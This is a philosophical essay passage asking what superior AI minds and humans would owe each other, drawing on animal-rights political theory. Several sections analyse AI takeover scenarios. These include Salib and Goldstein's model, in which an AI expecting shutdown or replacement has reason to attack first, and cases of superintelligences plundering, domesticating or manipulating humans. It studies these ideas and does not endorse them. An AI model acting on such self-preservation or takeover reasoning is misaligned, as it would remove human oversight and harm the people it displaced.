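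Much would need working out, including how voting would work. If a mind could make a million copies of itself and each copy had a vote, humans would soon be a tiny minority. Kymlicka's theory of national minorities suggests giving humans reserved seats, or a veto over laws that mainly affected them, though he has not proposed this for this case.

Human citizens might also need interpreters. They could say what they wanted, but many laws would concern things they did not understand. A superior mind could act like the carer in Donaldson and Kymlicka's account of dependent agency. It would explain the options, translate a person's wishes into a position on the law, and check the result against that person's later reactions.

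*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of roughly this kind, in which humans and AI systems shape their society's values together. The AI would use empathy and self-reflection to infer what people intend, while humans would keep the final decision. Zeng and colleagues want human oversight partly because a system that understands people well could also deceive and manipulate them. They also expect human values to change as AI develops. That would be worrying if the AI were far more persuasive than humans, because people might come to want whatever suited it.

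Rawls's theory offers some protection because it treats citizens as "self-authenticating" sources of claims. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read him, this means a state should not examine citizens' inner lives to decide whether their claims deserve attention. An interpreter could advise a human citizen and even try to change her mind, but it could not overrule her on the grounds that it had a better model of what she really wanted. Most human adults can speak for themselves, whereas someone has to infer what a cow wants from her behavior.

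Risse suggests basing a joint society on public reason, the idea that citizens should justify laws to one another in terms that all of them can accept. He adds this scenario to those that the physicist Max Tegmark has described for politics after an intelligence explosion. Between humans and superior minds, public reason would presumably rule out any law that could be justified only in terms no human could follow. Some good laws would fail that test, and superior minds would have to spend a great deal of effort on explanation. But humans would then have grounds to reject a law without relying on their interpreters' good faith.

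If the interpreters did abuse their position, the result could resemble domestication. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test", which would judge whether an AI was superintelligent by how it treated weaker agents. The AI would have to care for them, control them, use them for its own ends and morally justify what it did. Bouneffouf et al. believe that an AI that passed would recognise and avoid the risk of "domesticating" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy.

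Bouneffouf and colleagues illustrate the test with a household robot that earns rewards only for how well the home runs. It shares the house with a simple cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The household robot gets no instructions on how to treat them. An observer would watch whether it helped them, restricted them or let them fail, and would ask it to explain its choices. They propose the test but report no results.

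Their mathematical version of the test does not match what they say about domestication. It scores an AI from 0 to 1 on using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit, and preserving itself. To pass, the AI must reach thresholds set well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, while the threshold for care must fall within a limited range. The test does not score moral justification. A mind that treated humans as Donaldson and Kymlicka would want should score low on use and control, so it would fail. A farmer who cared for his sheep but sent the lambs to slaughter would be more likely to pass.

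Bouneffouf and colleagues are more helpful about what could go wrong. They say a dominant AI might exploit weaker ones, guide them as a benevolent overseer or ignore them. Exploiting humans would violate their basic rights under any status. Paternalism and indifference would be harder to detect, because a mind could become paternalistic or indifferent without meaning harm. If humans were citizens, indifference might take the form Bauböck worries about for animals in the agora. Humans could keep their votes while the important decisions moved to bodies that worked too fast for them.

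### The town and the river

Suppose a town of 20,000 people takes its water from a river, and superior minds plan a project upstream that would divert most of the flow. The townspeople are in the position of the antelope below the dam. The most direct guidance is Donaldson and Kymlicka's rule against blocking waterways that Kingston's animals need. The other terms in the table are inferences from what they say about animals and, in the last row, from Hooley's proposal for protectorates.

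| Status of the town | Before the works | During the works | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Get the town's consent to any loss of water, or change the plan | Keep to the agreed flow and let the town's inspectors check it | Repair any harm and leave the town to run itself |
| Denizenship | Choose a design that keeps residents supplied, even if it costs more | Provide other water before the river falls, and move nobody out | Remove any new hazards and continue to respect the right to stay |
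| Citizenship | Decide jointly with the town, for reasons that humans can follow | Spread the costs across the whole society | Compensate the town and let it reopen the decision |
| Protectorate | Oppose or amend the plan on the town's behalf | Stop other superior minds from taking more than the plan allows | Restore the supply and give up any emergency powers |

Citizenship is the fullest status, but it might not save the river. A joint society could follow every rule and still decide that the works mattered more than the town. In the 1930s, Massachusetts abolished four towns to build the Quabbin Reservoir, which supplies Boston, even though the towns' residents were full citizens. A self-governing town could refuse, but only because sovereignty also covers burdens that cross a border, since the works would be outside its territory.

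Denizens could not veto the project, but they could insist on having water. They could also take part in the decision if the river valley were a commons with its own government, as in the newer theory. The town could then run its internal affairs while sharing authority over the river. Beavers would need humans to represent them, but the townspeople could sit on the commons' council themselves. This combination seems to suit the town better than any single status, because it protects the town's water without letting superior minds run its affairs.

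Under a protectorate, the residents would depend on a protector from the same group as the builders. Hooley's emphasis on states restraining their own citizens at least addresses this problem, since it would require superior minds to police one another. But unless the terms of the protectorate ruled it out, the protector might move the residents from their home to a wetter valley because that was the easiest way to keep them safe.

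Speed would be a problem under every status. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of ordinary progress in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, a construction project could take away a town's river between two council meetings. Just as humans in the agora have to work at the animals' pace, superior minds would have to delay such projects until people had read the plans, argued about them and looked for mistakes.

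Humans' claims to help would change if the shortage came from a drought rather than from someone diverting the river. Citizens could expect help because they belong to the society. A self-governing town could expect it only in a real disaster, and could refuse it. Denizens would have a weaker claim, since their neighbors in the valley would not have caused the shortage. A protector might help without waiting for a request. This would be welcome in the first dry summer, but acting unasked could become a habit.

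Even a fair remedy could leave the town less independent. Suppose the superior minds went ahead with the works and built a pipeline that gave the town more water than the river ever had. Whoever controlled the valve could threaten to close it whenever the town passed a law they disliked. To repair the harm properly, the superior minds would have to leave enough water in the river or give the town control of the pipeline and its source.

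## Which premises of the animal argument also hold for humans facing superior minds?

Donaldson and Kymlicka's account of what humans owe animals relies on four premises. The first is that basic rights do not depend on intelligence. The second is that humans owe animals redress for domesticating some of them and displacing others. The third is that animals cannot argue their own case in human politics, so humans must find other ways to give them a say. The fourth is that the groups can live apart, or share a place, on terms that last. Each premise has to be checked again for humans under superior minds, because humans differ from animals in ways that matter to all four.

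### Basic rights and intelligence

"Human supremacism" here means the view that humans have rights because they are superior to other animals. Kymlicka (2024), in *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, traces it to the origins of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher and one of the declaration's theorists, wanted human rights to raise humanity above "animality". Later theorists mostly dropped this idea. In the 1980s, Henry Shue and James Nickel based human rights on basic interests such as security and subsistence, the standard threats to them, and the duty of institutions to prevent those threats. This reasoning did not require ranking humans above anything, and neither saw it as a problem that it might also cover animals.

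Kymlicka argues that in the past fifteen years or so, some philosophers have revived the ranking of humans above animals under the name of dignity. Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that only aristocrats once held and all humans now share, and he contrasts governing people with using a cattle prod to drive cows. George Kateb calls humanity the greatest type of being on earth.

If superior minds also lived on earth, Kateb's claim might no longer be true. They would rank above humans on any scale of reasoning that ranks humans above cows. People who had used that scale to justify using cattle prods on cows would have no principled objection if superior minds governed them by fear. They could say that it hurt, but they would already have rejected pain as a sufficient reason to spare the cow. Shue and Nickel's argument would still hold, because people would still need food and safety.

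This premise therefore holds for humans, and most humans can also appeal to a second ground. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a person's standing rests on moral reasoning and on pursuing a conception of the good, rather than on qualities humans share with shrimp. They remark that nobody really doubts that pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". Most adults can feel and reason morally, so a superior mind that accepted either ground would have to respect them. Infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities would be less secure if it accepted only the second ground. Rawls counted children because they can develop these capacities, and put off a full discussion of the harder cases.

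Kymlicka also argues that human supremacism already harms humans. Many groups treated as subhuman have asserted their humanity by stressing how different humans are from animals, as the American civil rights movement did. He thinks this strategy backfires. In experiments, people who read a newspaper story about human superiority over animals expressed more prejudice against human outgroups, while those who read that animals share valued human traits became more likely to treat outgroups as equals.

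*On Kymlicka on Human Supremacism* (2019), a blog post on an earlier essay by Kymlicka, replies that the participants were mostly North American undergraduates and that the effect may be brief. The effect might even come from thinking about superiority of any kind, including that of one toothpaste over another. The post adds that likening animals to humans seems to reduce dehumanisation, while likening humans to animals seems to increase it. These are good reasons for caution about the experiments, but the moral argument doesn't depend on them. The experiments also concern human psychology, and nobody knows whether a superior mind that looked down on humans would also look down on weaker minds of its own kind.

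Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, extends the criticism to AI ethics and warns against policies that classify agents by type. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. If the only reason for such a law is that machines are not human, it sets a bad precedent for humans who may one day live under laws that machines write. But there are other reasons to deny personhood. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, opposes it for current systems partly because companies could use it to shift blame onto machines that own nothing. He would reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

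### Whether greater minds matter more

Most people would save a child from a fire before a dog, and many would say this is because the child has a richer mental life. If a superior mind's mental life were richer than the child's by as wide a margin, the same reasoning would favor saving the superior mind before the child.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a version of this view in which a person's standing rises with their degree of sentience. They say it would create a caste system, with humans presumably at the top until somebody built an AI more sentient than humans. It would also rank humans against one another, since some people feel pleasure and pain much less than others do. This objection is strong against a continuous scale, but weaker against a view that places all superior minds above all humans and treats the members of each group as equals.

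Utilitarians can reach a similar result without ranking anyone. They count equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever enjoys them. If a superior mind got a thousand times as much happiness as a human from the same electricity, utilitarians would have a reason to give the electricity to the superior mind. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a creature a "utility monster". Equal consideration is therefore not enough to protect humans from minds with much larger interests.

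Donaldson and Kymlicka can accept that one death may be a greater loss than another, because in their theory the right not to be sacrificed does not depend on the size of the loss. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2014), the theory forbids killing a baboon for its organs even to save five humans. By the same reasoning, superior minds must not kill a human to save five of their own, however great that loss would be. If they could save only one life, they might still be permitted to save one of their own rather than a human.

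Many people would take a baboon's organs but think that superior minds may not take theirs. They need a reason that separates the two cases, and the most promising one is a threshold. Rawls compared moral personality to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as a point at the centre. On this view, baboons are outside the circle, and humans are inside it along with superior minds. That position is consistent and would protect most humans, but only if superior minds drew the circle in the same place.

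If greater minds mattered more, and enough benefit to them could justify sacrificing humans, much less of the theory would remain. Basic rights would become strong presumptions. Superior minds would still have reason to keep promises and repair the damage they caused, but a large enough gain could outweigh these duties too. The town would probably get compensation for its river instead of a veto. Its other defence would be that outsiders understood it too poorly to manage it well, but superior minds might learn enough to do so.

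### Who owes redress

Humans owe domesticated animals membership because they brought those animals into human society as a lower caste and bred them to depend on it. Newly created superior minds would have done nothing like this to humans. The description might fit the minds better, since people would have made them to work and would probably have owned them, sold their labour and kept the power to switch them off.

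Marx and Tiefensee suggest that if sophisticated robots have interests that matter, pressing a robot's emergency kill button could violate its rights, and humans could not rightly force it to clear mines. Estrada criticises the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson's paper "Robots should be slaves" for proposing what he considers a permanent underclass. If superior minds had once been such an underclass and could be wronged, humans might owe them redress.

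Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would most likely result from deliberate design. Their makers would then resemble the parents in Palmer's theory, who owe their children care because they chose to have them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want society to consider whether to create such persons at all before anyone does, which seems wise because not creating them is the easiest way to avoid the obligation.

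Such a debt would not entitle superior minds to rule. Freed slaves had a claim to equal membership and compensation, but not to ownership of their former masters. The company that sold the minds' labour would owe far more than the town's residents, and a newborn there would owe nothing. Chesterman warns that comparing AI systems with oppressed humans can trivialise the achievements of human rights, because a system may only simulate suffering.

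Superior minds that took a town's river would owe redress for it, just as human colonisers do. They could also acquire obligations more slowly, through something like domestication. If they ran every farm, hospital and power station for three generations, until no human knew how, humans would depend on them, have no immediate way of living apart and be subject to their decisions, as domesticated animals are to ours. The first generation might have agreed to this because it was convenient, but their grandchildren would have had no choice. The argument for membership would then apply to humans almost as it does to domesticated animals.

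Humans might also have a claim that does not depend on having been wronged. Kymlicka and Donaldson thought the oxen Bill and Lou had earned their retirement by working for the college for ten years. If superior minds learned to reason from human writing, they would have benefited from the work of many people. This claim is weaker than the oxen's, because many of the writers would be dead and few would have meant to help build such minds. It would still give superior minds some reason to treat humans as more than strangers.

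The lack of an initial debt affects the three statuses differently. Citizenship is the hardest to claim at first, because Donaldson and Kymlicka base it so heavily on domestication. They describe self-government as a remedy for colonisation, but it requires no past injustice, because the interest it protects, in keeping a way of life tied to a place, exists before any coloniser arrives. Humans would therefore start with a better claim to keep governing their own territory than to join a society of superior minds.

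### Humans can speak for themselves

The premise that the weaker party cannot argue its own case does not hold for humans, which makes their position much stronger. Most adult humans can weigh moral reasons and act on them, which Marx and Tiefensee require of anyone with duties. They could therefore be citizens with responsibilities as well as rights, which would also satisfy Grandjean. They could also help to write laws, as Bauböck requires of political equals. Unlike cows, humans can make agreements, so a superior mind could wrong them by breaking one.

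Humans can also organise. Estrada cites Anthony Nocella, a scholar of animal studies, who says that an animal may maul its captor and escape, but only human activists can turn this into political resistance. Oppressed humans have led their own movements, and Nocella quotes the political prisoner Jalil Muntaqim as saying, "We are our own liberators."

However, being able to speak does not guarantee that others will treat what you say as a reason. A superior mind might view humans the way Marx and Tiefensee want us to view dogs, thinking about care or training instead of blame. It would then treat the town council's refusal as a symptom of anxiety and try to calm the council down.

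By Marx and Tiefensee's standard, a moral agent doesn't have to evaluate reasons as well as everyone else, so superior minds would be mistaken to deny that humans are moral agents just because humans reason less well. The same standard limits what superior minds could demand, since humans could not be at fault for breaking a rule that no human could understand.

People can also have a say over details while someone else decides everything important. Bailey reports that Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish between an animal's "micro agency", which is making choices within a relationship that exists to serve humans, and its "macro agency", which is choosing how to live and whether to have anything to do with humans. A town that could vote on its parks and schools but never refuse the arrangement with superior minds would have only micro agency.

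Humans might also be poor judges of the other side's claims. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know which place in society they would occupy, which requires them to consider each place in turn. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could consider the position of an artificial person, which might have no inner life. They think that an artificial person trained on human writing would understand us much better than we would understand it. So the townspeople could explain why they needed the river, but if the superior minds said that they needed it more, the town might not be able to tell whether this was true.

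Donaldson and Kymlicka can assume that the stronger party is capable of having duties, because that party is human, but we can't assume this about superior minds. Marx and Tiefensee imagine a robot that steps on someone's foot. If it did so because its software froze, it is not to blame. A more autonomous robot might set its own goals and still be a kind of psychopath, highly intelligent but unable to understand what morality requires. Blaming it would be pointless too.

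A superior mind that could not understand that killing is wrong would be to humans what Milburn says a wolf is to a deer. It could kill people without violating their rights, and any duty to prevent the harm would fall on others, including the people who built it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current language models are already good at analysing moral questions but act on their understanding very inconsistently. The comparison with animals therefore depends on the assumption that a superior mind would lack moral understanding, which may not be true.

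### Living apart or sharing a place

Donaldson and Kymlicka can draw boundaries around wildebeest because they follow the same routes every year. Superior minds would be less predictable. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, an artificial person could split into any number of duplicates, merge them, restore an earlier copy of itself and survive indefinitely. Only the supply of computing power would limit its numbers. If superior minds used one per cent of a region's electricity and their use doubled every year, they would need all of it within seven years.

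Terms that merely kept the two groups apart would therefore not last unless they also limited how much land, water and power superior minds could use. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose a limit of this kind for humans, whose population should grow only as far as existing settlements can sustain it. Unlike rats, superior minds could choose to follow such a limit. But it would have to apply before they made copies, because if each copy had basic rights, deleting the surplus would violate them.

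Without such limits, humans could lose their homes to neighbours who never meant them any harm. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* discusses the popular thought experiment in which aliens farm humans as humans farm animals. It notes that humans are an unwelcome invasion for most other animals, whatever those humans eat. Vegans also live in houses and drive on roads that displace wildlife, so we would still be in serious trouble if powerful aliens treated us the way many vegans treat animals.

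In some ways, humans and artificial persons might live apart more easily than humans and wolves do. Artificial persons would need computing power and energy but no food, so they could settle in places where humans and other animals cannot live. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in the city, but add that data centres still draw on resources that humans share. The premise therefore holds only if superior minds can and do limit their own growth.

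Rawls thought justice applies where people are similar enough in power that no one can dominate the rest, where everyone is vulnerable to attack, and where resources are scarce but not desperately so. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that artificial persons might not live under these conditions. Such persons could cooperate with humans but would not need to.

Inequality of power is a bigger problem for Rawls than for Donaldson and Kymlicka, who think that humans owe cows justice even though humans are far more powerful. Their test is whether each party can respect the other's claims and still survive. An orca can't, because it has to kill other animals to eat. A superior mind could if, for example, it had another source of energy and could leave a town's river alone. It might gain little from cooperating with humans because it is so much more powerful, but that doesn't mean it owes them nothing.

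### Could the bar for membership rise above human reach?

Marx and Tiefensee end their paper with two possible futures. In one, robots can achieve their goals only by joining the wider community, so they may have to become full citizens. In the other, robots reach human intelligence, quickly surpass it and no longer need humans, and they may not care about human well-being. Marx and Tiefensee write that, in the worst case, extending citizenship to robots "might be the least of our worries". They suggest that designers could try to steer robots towards moral conduct, or that humans would have to stop developing AI before it got out of control.

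Marx and Tiefensee's test of membership in the political community is whether a being has a stake in public cooperation, and they denied that the lone man's dog has one. If a devoted superior mind met all of a person's needs, that person would be in a position rather like the dog's, and by the same reasoning might belong to a household but not to the political community. They could reply that humans also need friends, work and a public life that no guardian can provide. But even a person who wanted none of these would have a stake in the laws governing what guardians could do to people.

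Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use a different test, which requires each person to have at least a minimum degree of Rawls's capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. But Rawls set that minimum at what someone needs to be a fully cooperating member of society, which depends partly on the society. A person who cannot read could take a full part in medieval village life but would struggle in a modern office. If superior minds ran their common affairs through plans that took them seconds to agree on and humans years to read, perhaps no human could cooperate fully, even though human abilities had not changed.

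Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that a threshold is principled only if it measures what gives someone standing. Reading quickly is not part of a sense of justice. This is a good argument against anyone who raised the threshold on purpose to exclude humans. It offers less protection if the work simply became harder and humans gradually dropped out.

They also argue that when an agent's moral competence is indistinguishable from our own, we should presume it is our equal without testing it. Humans could not rely on that presumption if superior minds used themselves as the standard, because the difference would be obvious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt in to a constitution designed for artificial persons, but they leave the question open. A right to join would be worth little if new members had to perform as well as existing ones.

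Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach would serve humans better. It starts from who already belongs to a society, so humans who lived and worked with superior minds would be members, and the society would have to slow down or provide interpreters for them. People who deny cows membership because cows cannot follow a political debate would find it hard to claim this help for themselves if they could not follow the superior minds' debates.

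A society of superior minds might also compromise by giving adult humans the partial citizenship that Marx and Tiefensee give children, though the adults, unlike children, would never outgrow that status.

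## Would superior minds have reason to accept such terms, and would that be enough?

Donaldson and Kymlicka published their terms for animals in 2011, and humans have not accepted them. Companies still raise animals for slaughter, and planners still route railways through land that wild animals need. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the industrial mistreatment of animals as legal and common, and say consumers will not bear even small costs to prevent it.

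This record shows that a stronger party can hear a good argument for restraint and carry on as before. It is weaker evidence about nonhuman minds, because one species is a small sample and people eat meat partly out of taste and habit, which a superior mind might not share. Habitat loss is probably a better guide than farming, because people can destroy a habitat without any interest in the animals living there. Similarly, a superior mind with no use for humans could still want their land, water and electricity.

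Unlike pigs, humans could also offer superior minds something in return for good treatment, at least for a while.

### Moral conviction

A superior mind might keep to the terms because it thought they were right, but great intelligence would not guarantee this. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests eight principles that sentient superintelligences might hold, though he admits he has no empirical evidence for them. One is that morality grows with sentience, so such minds would be kinder and fairer than people. He has low confidence in this principle, partly because power corrupts and because a mind could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He is more confident that superior minds would differ from one another more than humans do. The best would be better than any human, but the worst would be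 more malicious than people can imagine, so humans might need the best to protect them.

Much would also depend on which moral view a superior mind held. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* discusses "Clippy", an imaginary AI often used as an example by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Clippy wants only to make paperclips, and it kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian would have a similar reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are not the most efficient way of turning matter into pleasure. He thinks humans at their best have a trait he calls niceness, which means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. A nice agent that woke up in an alien civilisation would not kill the aliens even if it could get away with it. Yudkowsky thinks only humans, or at least only evolved creatures, have this trait by default,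 and that AIs will not. Carlsmith says he may be right.

Even a superior mind that accepted Donaldson and Kymlicka's whole theory might not leave humans alone, because it would see humans violating animals' basic rights on farms. Carlsmith notes that liberals respect national borders and private homes, but not when someone is torturing a child inside. To get people to sympathise with taking over an alien world, Yudkowsky gives the aliens something like factory farms.

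Donaldson and Kymlicka could reply that Japan has no right to take over Honduras to reduce its murder rate. But murder is illegal in Honduras, whereas human law permits the slaughter of animals. A superior mind could, without contradiction, close the slaughterhouses and leave humans to govern everything else, just as outsiders may stop a genocide without staying to rule. So people who hope superior minds will be moral should also expect those minds to make moral demands of humans.

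### Hoping for the same from one's successors

A superior mind might also expect stronger minds to replace it one day. Van Belle coins the word "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", for the idea that such a mind would treat humans roughly as it hoped its successors would treat it. For example, it might leave a town its river because it would want its successor to leave it enough electricity. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle.

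The successor would have received nothing from the earlier mind's kindness to humans, so it would have nothing to repay. The kindness might still help if the successor learned from its predecessor's example. If the two minds were similar enough, it might also be evidence that the successor would show the same restraint. But a mind worried about its successor could protect itself more reliably by refusing to build one, or by building one that shared its goals, than by being kind to humans.

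Many AI researchers expect machines to surpass humans, so we are already in the position that Van Belle describes. He compares this to learning that aliens who have watched all our broadcasts will arrive in 2040, and asks whether we would try to become better people before they landed. The best available evidence about recurprocity is discouraging, because the prospect of superior minds does not seem to have changed how most people treat animals so far.

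Van Belle is equally confident that superior minds will put their own needs above those of humans, which he calls the gradualist principle, or speciesism. A mind could hold both principles, treating humans as it hoped a successor would treat it while expecting that successor to put itself first too. But it would then protect humans only when this required little sacrifice, so the town would lose its river once superior minds needed the water. Animal welfare laws protect animals in roughly the same way now.

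How much protection recurprocity would offer depends on what counts as a need. If superior minds put themselves first only when they could not otherwise survive, as an orca does, humans would be fairly safe. If they counted every useful project as a need, recurprocity would protect hardly anyone.

Van Belle mentions other reasons for superior minds to value humans. They might preserve humanity in case a mind without a living body could not reproduce some human experiences. Like a conservationist's concern for a species, this would not rule out killing some humans. They might also judge humanity by its part in creating them. In his sample scorecard, humans do well on investment in AI but badly on the quality of the data they use and on thinking ahead about coexistence. Basic rights, such as a newborn's right to live, do not have to be earned in this way.

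### The case for trade

Salib and Goldstein look for a reason that would hold even if AI systems did not care about humans at all. They begin with current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If a system could plan as well as people but had somewhat different goals, the company would gain by switching it off and replacing it with a more obedient one. The system could foresee this, so it would have a reason to strike first.

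They model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, meaning try to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs under current law | Payoffs if AIs can make contracts and own property |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
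| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Under current law, the two sides face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and each ends up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

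The two sides could not avoid conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans would lose about as much from such a right as AIs would gain, so AIs would have reason to fear that humans would later withdraw it.

Small trades are different, since an ordinary court can enforce them and both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. If each trade were worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each would have more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. AIs would need the right to own property, or anyone could take what they had earned. They would also need the right to sue people who harmed them, because otherwise an offer from a human would be more like a threat.

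Even with these rights, a side that expected an attack would do best to attack, so each would need some reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help show that humans meant to cooperate. They leave out discounting, or valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But with their numbers, if each trade counted for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For peace to be the better choice, trade would have to be more valuable, or both sides would have to discount later gains even less.

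There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these were all humans with similar abilities, and each group had plenty to offer the other.

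In Salib and Goldstein's proposal, humans grant rights to AIs, but if superior minds ran the courts, humans would depend on those rights instead. Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue even if AIs became better than humans at every job. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, although the accountant takes twice as long. A superior mind might likewise pay people to maintain its computers while it worked on something more valuable.

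However, a bargain that keeps the peace need not be fair. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 per cent of the total from fighting, so it should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. By the same arithmetic, if superior minds had a 90 per cent chance of winning, humans could expect only 8 per cent from a war and might have to accept a peace that gave them little more.

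### Why a selfish mind might not take everything

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues more boldly that self-interest could restrain even a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and is too strong for any government to punish. He imagines that it wants zinc to make paperclips and that humans produce the zinc. If several such minds controlled different regions, people could move to whichever took the least. If one mind controlled everything, it would still have a reason to leave people something, because they would have no reason to keep producing if it took everything.

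Thompson works out when such a mind would tax people instead of plundering them. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything now, and *s* what it can seize in each later period, when people produce much less. Let *T* be what it can collect in tax every period. Finally, let *δ* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience, so that a *δ* of 0.9 means it values income in the next period at 90 per cent of income today. It will prefer to tax if

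*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If a superintelligence could either seize 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 every year in tax, it would choose to tax as long as its discount factor *δ* was at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers recommend designing AIs to care only about the short term for safety, but he warns against this because he thinks it could encourage a powerful AI to plunder.

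Thompson adds that even a mind with only one chance to steal might decide to pay. Humans could produce just enough for themselves, leaving almost nothing to take, until the mind paid in advance for more. But people would have to coordinate to hold back, a problem his model leaves out because it treats humanity as a single player. He also doesn't consider that the mind might use threats to make people work.

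He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the superintelligence, they have nowhere else to go, and the superintelligence is short-sighted.

A successful livestock farmer behaves like Thompson's patient superintelligence. She doesn't slaughter her whole herd in one year, and she pays for feed and a vet because healthy animals produce more. Thompson accepts that his argument also covers slavery. He says a rational slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased what the slaves produced. But harmful treatment can be profitable too, which is why people breed chickens that grow too fast for their legs to support them. Thompson's argument therefore gives humans some reason to expect to survive, but not to expect citizenship, denizenship or self-government, since all three rule out using people in this way.

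### When humans have nothing left to trade

Trade protects humans only while their work is worth more to superior minds than the resources humans use. Salib and Goldstein explain that this depends on what such minds are short of. A mind short of computer chips could gain by hiring people and paying them in food and electricity, because people do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, so a mind short of energy would do better to maintain its own computers and take the power that humans were using. Trade would also end if a mind had all the time, energy and computing power it could use. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from it.

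Thompson considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might incidentally do them great harm, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and would have more reason to pay if the harm were worse. But a stronger reason to pay would not give humans anything the superintelligence wants.

A superior mind's patience would not protect humans at this stage either. A farmer who plans far ahead is more likely to replace her horses with a tractor. If machines could eventually produce more zinc than people on the same land, a patient mind would have a stronger reason to clear the people off it. Green Mountain College decided that its oxen Bill and Lou, who had ploughed for ten years, ate too much once they were idle. A superior mind could make the same argument about the electricity used by humans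 whose work had lost its value.

### What makes a boundary hold

Humans with nothing to trade would be much like wild animals whose land people want. The terms would then depend on whether superior minds had some reason other than trade to respect boundaries. Carlsmith uses "boundaries" for the limits of the spaces that properly belong to someone, from a person's body or back yard to a whole country. Disliking what happens inside such a space does not by itself entitle others to interfere. He asks, without answering, whether wild animals have rights to their territory. If Donaldson and Kymlicka are right that they do, humans have been crossing such boundaries for centuries.

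Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips. Their neighbours have no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. But the paperclip lovers are cleverer and better organised, and they gradually and legally come to own most things. Everyone else keeps a large, secure back yard, while most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from an invasion.

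Self-government could leave humans like those neighbours, safe at home but without a say over anything else. Even their homes might not be safe if the boundaries protected only property rights. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that all sentient beings could lose their property or die out through entirely legal competition.

Carlsmith says that in Yudkowsky's picture, only hard power or ethics can make a boundary hold, and AIs will have all the power and no ethics. Carlsmith accepts that the practical benefits of respecting boundaries often depend on both sides having roughly comparable power. But he thinks it is too early to dismiss those benefits, because humans and AIs may go through stages, on the way to much stronger AI, when they are close enough in power to need each other's cooperation.

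If so, humans should settle the terms during those stages. They could write the terms into law, keep control of some of the land, chips and electricity that superior minds would need, and try to build AIs that value them for their own sake. Later, humans would have much less to bargain with. They could hope that superior minds would feel the solidarity with them that Cochrane wants voters to feel with animals, or they could resist as Cavalieri's animals do, but superior minds would decide whether either made any difference.

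### A kind master

Sparrow's argument in *Friendly AI will still be our master* implies that superior minds would still dominate humans even if they had the ethics to accept such terms and kept every promise. He says power must be "hostage to reason" to be compatible with freedom. Rulers must listen to the people and justify their actions in terms the people accept, and the people must be able to stop them if the justification fails, as a last resort by overthrowing them. Humans could not stop a superior mind, even a kind one that listened to them and justified its actions.

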